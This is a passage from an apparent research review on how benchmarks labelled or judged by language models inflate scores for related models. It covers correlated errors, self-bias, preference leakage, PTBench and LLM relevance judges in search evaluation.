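p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett and colleagues use the formula for true-or-false claims, where two wrong answers always match. With four options, two wrong answers can differ, so the result must also be multiplied by the rate at which they match.

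*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a plausible value for ρ. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators was taken as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation and the 60% from HELM, an agent as accurate as A would score about 63 against the teacher's labels, and one as accurate as C about 71. These inputs come from different tests, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests that the distortion between ordinary models is modest. The weaker agent gains 3 points and the stronger one loses 9, but the stronger one still ranks higher.

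Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers on HELM as the answer key. Each key produced scores that were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate models.

B's errors would have to correlate with the teacher's at 0.80, far above Kohli's average. But some pairs of models on HELM almost always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two Llama models, one built on the other's language model, did so on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and the questions they both got wrong made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between those two models. A benchmark designer who avoided using a teacher and an agent from the same company would still have allowed that pair.

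*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with a statistic called CAPA, which uses the formula for Cohen's kappa with different inputs. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own output probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If we treat each answer as certain, B and the teacher have an observed agreement of 0.84 and an expected agreement of 0.46, which equals A's score. CAPA is therefore 0.70 for B and the teacher, and zero for A and C.

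They then had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were right. Scores rose with similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models also resemble good judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%. On the multiple-choice version, which had a real answer key, they scored 41% and 51% respectively, a reversal like B's over C. The study can't establish that similarity caused it, and experiments that change which model writes the test are better suited to measuring self-bias. In a separate analysis of 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy rose.

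#### Is it just that some questions are hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to interpret both sets of results. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their errors will coincide even if the models are unrelated. When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the calculation of expected agreement, the excess correlation on HELM shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so it would treat questions as hard if all the models failed them because of a shared blind spot.

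Kohli found evidence to the contrary. He estimated difficulty from disagreement among the human annotators. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between his panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters, or 13.5% when he used finer difficulty groups.

When scored against teacher labels, an agent that gives the same wrong answer as the teacher gets the point, whatever caused the shared error. The cause does affect the ranking. If a task leads every agent to the teacher's wrong answer, every score rises by one point and the order stays the same. If the task misleads only models that resemble the teacher, those models move up.

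#### Choosing a different teacher, or several

Using a teacher from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used numerical estimation questions, models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Tieman and Markou had somewhat more success by selecting models whose responses differed in structure, measured by how well they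 compress together. In majority votes, groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

Having several models vote on a label, as some benchmarks do, doesn't help much either. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

His nine judges were worth 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, three judges are worth about 1.7. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

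#### Subjective tasks

Most of these tests have a correct answer, unlike a choice of lunch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) covers a task closer to preferences. People and models marked which themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York. Against the majority of five human annotators, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 and GPT-4 scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same Llama answers scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, 0.18 higher than against the human majority.

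Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied choices that have no right answer. They collected 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made in 120 web documents while reading for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance. In a typical document, with each reader or model choosing 14 of 70 sentences, two readers had 4.1 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. After correcting for sentence position and length, the typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

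The size of that gap depends on the method. Only the models were given an instruction. The study also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both alike halved the gap for the two leading models, but it remained clearly above zero. This is a problem for teacher labels because, if one of these models supplied the labels and the other was the agent, they could agree with each other far more often than either agreed with Ines.

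Calculating the inflation in a particular benchmark requires the users' own choices on at least a sample of its tasks, rather than these averages, because only the users' choices show which matches with the teacher are errors.

### What planted labels escape

A planted label can't be wrong about an invented user, so all 100 labels in the arithmetic above would be correct, leaving no errors for an agent to repeat. A and B would both score 60, and C would score 80.

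This holds only for the planted facts themselves. The full identity applies again to teacher labels built on them, such as the warning about chocolate in *P-ContextBench*.

The identity also applies if the benchmark is supposed to show how well an agent would serve real people. The right answer is then whatever a person with those forty orders would choose, and the planted label is a guess about that person. A generator may assign wraps to anyone who dislikes mess, and a related agent may predict wraps from the same description. The agent's answer will match the label and get the point, even if most people who dislike mess would prefer sushi.

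Real people also follow their own rules less closely than generated users do. A planted preference is usually a rule, and the generated user obeys it. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 computer scientists chose which steps a research assistant should take when writing reports for them, such as adding a section on datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on predicting their choices, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1. It scored 0.683 when given a person's past choices, but only 0.603 when given five rules the person had written about their ideal assistant.

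Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for some of their earlier questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672, about as well as GPT-5 did on the same questions. Consistency varied widely, with individual scores from 0.434 to 0.945. The changes often had reasons. One researcher first wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions because they suited the audience, but later rejected them because, as the reader, the researcher didn't need them. An invented user assigned a preference for definitions would have asked for them both times.

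## Experiments that change which model writes the test

The most direct way to measure self-bias is to keep the models under test the same and change which model writes the questions or labels. If a model does better on a test it wrote or labelled than its other results would suggest, authorship probably helped it.

Raw scores can't show whether a model does better on a test because it wrote it, since some models write easier tests than others. Suppose that models P and Q each write a test about Ines's lunches, and both models take both tests. On P's test, P scores 70 and Q scores 60. On Q's test, which is harder, P scores 55 and Q scores 53. P's lead is ten points on its own test and two on Q's, so changing the test's author changes the gap by eight points. Those eight points may come from P's gain on its own test, Q's gain on its own test, or both. Testing more models that wrote neither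 test helps to settle this, because their scores show how hard each test is.

### Seven models that wrote tests for each other

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote the questions and labels for a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. The models also took two tests with human labels, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

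To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on the human test

For example, if a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.10. If it scores 50% on the human test and the reference models also average 50%, its relative performance there is 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

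The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative performances on each test must average 1. An average of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group's mean on the mathematics tests they had written. If the group averaged 70%, that would be about seven percentage points.

Self-bias differed a lot between models. In mathematics, it ranged from −0.021 to 0.39. The model at 0.39 accounts for more than half of the total, and the other six averaged 0.056.

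The human tests were also an imperfect baseline. A statistical check indicated that two of the seven models had probably seen the mathematics questions in training, and four had seen the language questions. Having seen the questions would raise these models' scores on the human tests, making their self-bias look too low and the other models' self-bias look too high. These errors cancel in the averages, again because relative performances average 1 across the group.

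Yuan and colleagues then used a wider set of reference models and added a third task, common-sense reasoning. Average self-bias on the three tasks was between 0.08 and 0.12, and between 0.11 and 0.14 when the generators used a simpler method to write the tests.

### Wrong labels, topics and wording

A model might do well on a test it wrote because its answers repeat its own labelling errors, the questions cover topics it handles well, or their wording is easy for it to process. Yuan and colleagues measured these three effects separately.

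| Possible cause | Questions | Labels | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini's | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Whole test | The model's | The model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Each figure is the rise in a model's relative performance compared with the original human test. To isolate the effect of topics, the researchers needed people to reword and label each model's questions. This was impractical across so many settings, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

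Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topics make up 18% and 11%, and wording 15% and 9%. The parts sum to more than the measured self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 compared with 0.058 in language understanding), so these percentages are not shares of it. One possible reason is that a model mislabels more of the human-written questions than of its own, which would make the wrong-label figure too high.

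The figure for topics depends on o3-mini. Two of the seven models also come from OpenAI, and if they share errors with o3-mini, the topics row includes some of the effect of wrong labels. But the figure for wrong labels is almost four times the figure for topics in mathematics and seven times in language understanding, so wrong labels very probably have the largest effect.

This fits the arithmetic of teacher labels, since a model that takes a test it has labelled is its own teacher. Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own labels, on average, at least as often as with labels from a model picked at random from the group. If *pᵢ(y)* is the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and there are *T* models, the difference between the two rates is

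(1 / 2*T*²) × the sum of (*pᵢ(y)* − *pⱼ(y)*)² over all pairs of models and all answers

A sum of squares can't be negative, so two models agree with their own labels, on average, at least as often as they agree with each other. For example, suppose P picks the wrap for Ines 90% of the time and the soup 10%, while Q picks the wrap 30% of the time and the soup 70%. P agrees with its own labels 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and Q with its own 58% of the time, but they agree with each other only 34% of the time. The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so it holds for lunch orders as well as for algebra. It holds only on average because an indecisive model can agree more often with a decisive one than with itself.

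### Writing and judging in translation tests

The mathematics and language tests have answer keys, but many benchmarks for personalised agents use a judge. The same model may write the test and judge the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied these two jobs separately in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using translation between English and languages that models write less well, such as Bemba and Aymara.

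The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three translated them. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, with 1 as the best, and measured self-bias as follows:

self-bias = model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that a model ranks higher on its own test. When a model only wrote the texts, an independent scoring program ranked the translations. When it only judged, the texts came from FLORES-200, a collection by human authors. These are the averages for translation into English:

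| The model's job | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When each model did both jobs, all three ranked themselves first, and at most one of them can have been the best translator.

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that judging adds to the bias from writing. It doesn't show that the two effects add up or amplify each other, although the researchers conclude that they compound. All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less when they did both than when they only judged, and only Claude's combined figure is larger than the sum of its separate figures. The judging-only figures come from different texts, and the researchers say that they aren't directly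 comparable with the others.

Asking a model to write a question and its answer together can also make the question easier. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text along with its own reference translation. The texts were harder to translate when the models didn't also write translations. Gemini's Bemba texts had an error score (lower is better) of 8.49 when it wrote only the texts and 2.73 when it also supplied translations. Claude's scores differed much less, at 4.07 and 3.89. A model that has to supply a translation probably avoids texts that it can't translate well.

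Easier texts didn't consistently lead to more self-bias, though. On the Bemba texts that came with translations, self-bias was −0.591 for Gemini, −0.202 for GPT-4.1 and −0.617 for Claude. On the texts written without translations, it was −0.515, −0.253 and −0.763 respectively, so it was stronger for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on distinctive habits when they write in a language they know poorly. For example, about 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and Gemini was slightly better than the other two models at turning these texts into normal English. When the models wrote the source texts in English, self-bias was positive in some cases and negative in others, with a magnitude of at most about 0.15.

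The low figures for English matter because benchmarks for personalised agents are mostly in languages that models write well. On open-ended chatbot questions in English, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. Roughly half of GPT-4.1's figure seems to be general leniency, since its test also ranked Gemini 0.122 places higher and Claude 0.107 places higher than the other two tests did. A judge that gives many ties can improve every model's average rank, because tied answers share the better rank.

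### Newer models

Later experiments with newer models give mixed results. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on finding flaws in conversations. A generator model writes two conversations and plants a flaw in one, such as a refusal to answer a question that the source material answers. The tested model has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it came second and Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order. The second test had only 107 pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the first, and people had not checked it, but each model ranked higher on the test it wrote, as self-bias would predict.

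This experiment showed self-bias even though its labels were planted, so planting labels doesn't prevent it. The two author models may have been better at spotting flaws they had planted themselves because each associates evasiveness or disorganisation with particular features of an answer. Similarly, a generator may associate tidy eating with particular lunch orders, and the same model may then recognise that pattern more easily when it is the agent.

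*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found almost no self-bias on average, with models scoring only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family than on the rest. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks for agents that use online tools. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and a task entered the test only after an agent had completed it, so the labels reflect actions that had worked.

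The difference between a model's score on its own family's tasks and its score on the others ranged from −19.0 points for MiniMax-M3 to +28.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of this variation is probably noise, since OpenAI's models wrote only about 45 of the 750 tasks, judging by the published averages. The comparison also doesn't adjust for some families' tasks being easier. Still, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the others, and dropped from second place to third when Kamiński and colleagues excluded each model's own-family tasks.

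In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found differences on computer-science questions ranging from +2.6 points for OpenAI's models to −9.1 points for Claude. Claude's questions were harder for the whole panel of models, but only by about three points on the automatically scored ones, so Claude seems to have done unusually badly on its own test. Before measuring these differences, Zheng and colleagues had removed questions that a judge flagged as wrongly labelled. If wrong labels are the main cause of self-bias, this filtering would have removed much of it.

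Two other tests also showed no clear advantage. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) reports none for GPT-4.1 on scenarios that GPT-4.1 had generated. *PADMÉ* (2026) compares how accurately three models evaluated their own work as agents and the work of other models, and attributes the differences mainly to difficulty.

Experiments that change the judge find self-bias more consistently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *GAUGE* (2026) compares two judges of agents that serve simulated customers. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The two judges still ranked the agents very similarly, with a correlation of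 0.92.

The simulated user in a conversational benchmark helps to write the test, because its messages determine what the agent is told and when. *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the model playing the user for a GPT-5.5 agent, which moved the average score from 0.644 to 0.796. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Choosing simulators from the same company therefore doesn't make scores comparable, although the rankings moved less than the scores. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that scores with GPT-4o as the agent differed by almost nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. These experiments show how much a score depends on the simulated user, but they don't show whether agents do better when a related model plays the user.

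### What carries over to personalised agents

No published experiment seems to change only the model that makes the labels in a personalisation benchmark. The closest experiments change the judge or the generator.

*MemoryCD* (2026) uses reviews by real users as its reference answers. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged how well models had imitated them, and each tended to favour its own output. For instance, GPT-5 gave its own review summaries 5.9 out of 10, while Claude gave them 5.3 and Gemini 5.1. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a model rewrites benchmark prompts to suit a type of user, such as a beginner. The results were mostly similar when Qwen3-32B did the rewriting instead. This is mildly reassuring about model-written instructions, but it doesn't test model-made labels.

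If a benchmark uses teacher labels, wrong labels probably matter at least as much for personalised agents as they do in mathematics. When Yuan and colleagues had o3-mini check their generated mathematics tests, it judged about 88% of the labels correct. In the test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 was right less often than that when predicting real people's preferences, even with only two options. A less accurate teacher makes more errors for an agent to share. There is also no obvious equivalent of o3-mini to check the labels, because no model is an authority on whether Ines wanted the wrap.

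The small effect of wording is less likely to carry over to personalisation benchmarks. Rephrasing a mathematics question does not change the problem, but in a personalisation benchmark the generator may write the whole user record from which the agent has to infer the user's preferences. The way the generator expresses a preference for tidy food is then part of the evidence. The results from *RankJudge* suggest that a model can benefit from having written such evidence even when the labels are planted.

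In some benchmarks for personalised agents, such as *PersonaTrail* and *P-ContextBench*, one model writes both the instruction and the label. The translation results suggest that such a model will tend to write requests it can easily answer. It might write a meeting where Ines obviously wants her usual wrap, and avoid one where she is tired of wraps but hasn't said so. Agents would then score better than they would with real users. Using different models for the two jobs might make the requests more realistic, but it wouldn't necessarily remove self-bias, which persisted in the translation tests when models wrote only the source texts.

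These experiments compare models with one another, so low self-bias doesn't show that a benchmark's labels are right. If every model overlooks Ines's delivery addresses, they will all choose soup, and measured self-bias will be zero whichever model supplies the label. Shared mistakes like this are a particular concern for preferences, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other about what was worth highlighting far more than human readers did.

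The missing experiment would take little work on a benchmark with teacher labels, because the labels affect only the scoring. Researchers who had saved their agents' answers could have several models relabel the tasks and then rescore the answers. Doing this for runs with and without the user record would show how much each agent's personalisation gain depended on which model wrote the labels. With planted labels, they would also have to generate new user records.

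## Tests of models trained or built with the label maker

An agent can depend on the model that labels or judges its test even when the two are different models. Its developers may have trained it on that model's answers or built the model into it, for instance to pick which of Ines's forty orders the agent should read. Either choice can help the agent serve its user, but it can also lead the agent to repeat the label maker's mistakes. Both effects look like improvement when the agent is scored against that model's labels.

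### Students judged by their teachers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies of a small student model, Mistral-7B, each on a different teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They chose versions of both student models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because such training often uses answers from other language models.

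Pairs of students then answered the questions in two public tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), and both of their teachers judged whose answers were better. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval for two of the Mistral students:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, so the winner depended on who was judging. The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two judges:

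preference leakage score = ½ × [(*w*₁ − *m*₁) / *m*₁ + (*w*₂ − *m*₂) / *m*₂]

Here *w* is a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and *m* is its average win rate across both judges. GPT-4o's student wins 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o judges, which is 19.9% higher than its average of 45.95%. Gemini's student wins 63.2% of the time when Gemini judges, which is 16.9% higher than its average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched, as here, the score is close to how many percentage points a student's win rate changes when the judge changes (18.3).

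The score can't show which judge is biased. It would be positive even if GPT-4o were unbiased and only Gemini favoured its own student. So Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their majority verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

These are the average scores over both tests, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

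| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage. Perhaps neither favours its own students, or perhaps their preferences are so similar that each favours the other's student as much as its own. The score compares only those two students, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The result therefore doesn't establish that Llama would be a neutral judge of a model that had learned from GPT-4o.

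#### How closely related the models must be

In further tests with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage persisted when the student had learned from the judge only indirectly. The researchers trained fresh copies of Mistral on answers written by the original students. These copies were not trained on any answers by GPT-4o or Gemini, but leakage was still 19.3% when the students had answered the original prompts and 22.3% when they had answered new ones. This makes leakage harder to rule out for developers who train on public data, because they would have to know which model wrote the data and which model's answers that writer was trained on.

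Leakage was smaller when the judge was a relative of the teacher rather than the teacher itself. It was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Leakage depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. The 23.6% came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. Leakage was 5.2% when the student first learned from human-written answers and the teacher only indicated which of two responses it preferred. It was −2.7% when the student was not trained and only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. An agent that reads a few examples written by the judge is therefore much less of a concern than one trained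 on thousands of them.

#### What the students pick up

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. So the answers carry traces of the teacher, and a judge can apparently respond to these traces without being able to identify the student.

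To find out what the traces were, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove their style, format or wording while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. The remaining leakage may come from the content or from stylistic traces left after the rewriting.

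This distinction matters for personalised agents. A teacher's style can affect a judge who reads the agent's message to Ines, but not whether an order for a wrap matches a label, because the order has no tone or layout. A teacher's habits of content, such as assuming that tidy people eat wraps, can affect both the judge and the match.

Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming questions, which have more than one good answer. Li and colleagues write in one sentence that objective questions are more affected, but this seems to be a slip, since their heading, chart and examples all show the opposite. If subjective questions are more affected, personalised tasks should be too, but none of these tests involved answers tailored to a particular user.

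There is little evidence of how much leakage distorts public rankings. In a sample too small to establish much, three Vicuna models trained on the output of OpenAI models ranked an average of 1.33 positions higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

### PTBench, where a student overtook its teacher

PTBench shows how training on the label maker's output can complicate results in personalisation. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced this benchmark in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* to test whether a model can operate online services as a particular user would want. The model receives basic facts about the user, a history of the user's actions, descriptions of competing platforms, and a request that omits some details, such as an order for a hamburger with no address or delivery time. It must choose the platform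 that suits the user and write the commands, filling in the missing details from the user record.

GPT-4 Turbo generated almost all of the data. It described 15 platforms, three each for shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel, and wrote 24 commands for each platform. It gave 80 invented users basic facts, such as age and occupation, and implicit preferences, such as how much they care about price. It then played each user to produce a history that fitted those preferences, such as buying coffee from Walmart for $30. Finally, it wrote the users' requests and the solutions.

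The tested models are given the facts and the history, but not the implicit preferences. (*UserToolBench* (2026), a later benchmark for similar tasks, also hides the user's structured profile from the agent.) GPT-4 Turbo was given the preferences when it wrote the solutions, so it didn't have to guess from the history what the user likes. But even a known preference may not determine which platform is right. In the paper's shortened example, a user who has bought premium imported wines asks to open an account without naming a shop. The correct answer is MegaMart, whose description mentions a wide range of products. That choice is defensible, but a wine enthusiast might well prefer a specialist if one were available.

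The preferences are planted, but the label for the choice of platform comes partly from the teacher model. Huang and colleagues checked every test item by hand and describe inspecting the details in the commands. Such a check would catch a wrong address, but it can't establish where an invented person would prefer to shop.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,096 requests from 74 of the users and GPT-4 Turbo's solutions to them. They tested it on 1,083 other requests, 474 from the same users and 609 from six users who were not in the training data.

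| Model | Readable output | Right platform | All command details right | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.8% | 54.8% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.9% | 58.3% | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 78.6% | 38.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 95.8% | 73.7% | 34.2% | 26.8% |

The trained Qwen's overall score was more than eight percentage points higher than that of its teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, which had the best score of any untrained model. Qwen's lead comes from the choice of platform, the part of the task where the right answer is most a matter of opinion. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly better at getting all the command details right. If the two parts of the task were independent, multiplying their success rates would give overall scores of about 19% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25% for the trained Qwen, close to the actual figures.

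#### Skill, format or habit

Qwen may have improved partly by learning the required format, since the share of its outputs that were unreadable, and so scored zero, fell from 21% before training to 4% after. But format can't explain most of the improvement in choosing platforms. Among readable outputs, Qwen picked the right platform 48% of the time before training and 77% afterwards.

Qwen may also have become better at reading users' histories. Its overall score was almost the same for the six new users (26.6%) as for the users it had trained on (27.0%), so it hadn't just memorised individuals. It scored far lower without user data. It also improved on a separate public test of writing commands, which GPT-4 Turbo had not labelled for this study. This is good evidence of real skill with commands, but the test doesn't cover users' preferences.

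The results for the six new users are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4 Turbo had invented these users too, and they used the same 15 platforms and 360 commands. Qwen had trained on an average of about 470 solutions per platform. From these it could have learned which platform GPT-4 Turbo tends to pick for bargain hunters, or for people who want good service, and applied those associations to any user GPT-4 Turbo invented. It chose the right platform for 78.3% of requests from users it had trained on and 70.3% of requests from new users.

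PTBench has no judge model, so preference leakage in the strict sense can't occur. But if Qwen learned GPT-4 Turbo's tendencies, it would get points for making the same errors. Qwen was also trained with supervised fine-tuning, the method that produced the most leakage in experiments by Li and colleagues.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the solutions, but when it could no longer see the implicit preferences, it chose the same platform only 54.8% of the time. Either the histories don't reveal the preferences clearly, or GPT-4 Turbo is poor at inferring them. The trained Qwen scored 73.7%, so the visible material contains more information about the labels than GPT-4 Turbo used. That score doesn't show whether Qwen inferred the user's preferences or learned to predict GPT-4 Turbo's choices.

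Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result suggests that authorship doesn't have a large effect. It beat GPT-4 Turbo on platform choice by 3.4 percentage points, while GPT-4o, which is more closely related to the author than Claude is, got only 44.8%. If sharing the author's associations were a big advantage, the two OpenAI models should have done better. However, Claude's lead is about 37 requests out of 1,083, which could be chance, and Claude may be better at this part of the task. None of these models had the special training, so the comparison can't show what Qwen learned from 7,096 of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions.

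Relabelling the requests would help show whether Qwen learned to match platforms to preferences or learned GPT-4 Turbo's habits. Researchers would give several people the hidden preferences and the platform descriptions, and ask them to choose a platform for each request without seeing GPT-4 Turbo's choice. A model unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo could do this more cheaply, though it might share some of the same habits. Rescoring the models' answers against the new labels would show how much of Qwen's improvement remains. Noisier labels would shrink every gap between models, so the researchers should check how much the gaps between untrained models shrink too. If Qwen's advantage shrank much more than those gaps did, it had probably learned GPT-4 Turbo's habits.

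A version that takes more work would copy the design of the preference leakage experiment. The researchers would have a second model write solutions to the training requests, train another Qwen on those solutions, and score both students against each teacher's labels. Students that had learned to infer what users want would do about equally well on both sets of labels, but if they had learned their teacher's habits, each would do better on its own teacher's labels.

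### A judge inside the system

Developers can also have the label maker do part of an agent's work, which requires no training. The clearest evidence comes from search engines. A search engine typically collects candidate passages with a fast method, then orders them with a slower, more accurate one called a re-ranker. A language model can serve as the re-ranker by grading how relevant each passage is to the query. Researchers who want to test search engines cheaply also have language models grade the relevance of passages, and use the grades as labels. Because the task is the same, one model may both rank the passages and make the labels used to test the ranking.

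Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that tests labelled by an LLM judge become less reliable as more systems build in such a judge. She accepts that the technique can improve systems, and cites several studies in which human assessors found real gains from it.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-ranked the results of each of the 75 systems submitted to a task at TREC 2024, a long-running public evaluation of search technology. They used grades from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to assess relevance. The re-ranking consistently improved the results, according to the human labels.

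They then scored the re-ranked results with the same UMBRELA grades. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with these grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The systems had improved, but by much less than UMBRELA's grades suggested.

The order of the systems also became less reliable. Before re-ranking, UMBRELA's grades and the human assessors' grades put roughly 8% of pairs among the top 60 systems in opposite orders. After re-ranking, the figure was 18%. Among the top five systems, seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. The order of the best systems is uncertain, because people judged only 27 queries. The experiment is also a worst case, because the same grades both ordered the passages and scored them.

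Dietz uses BM25, a classic keyword search method, to illustrate the problem. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but that wouldn't make it a perfect search engine.

#### When the judge is related but not identical

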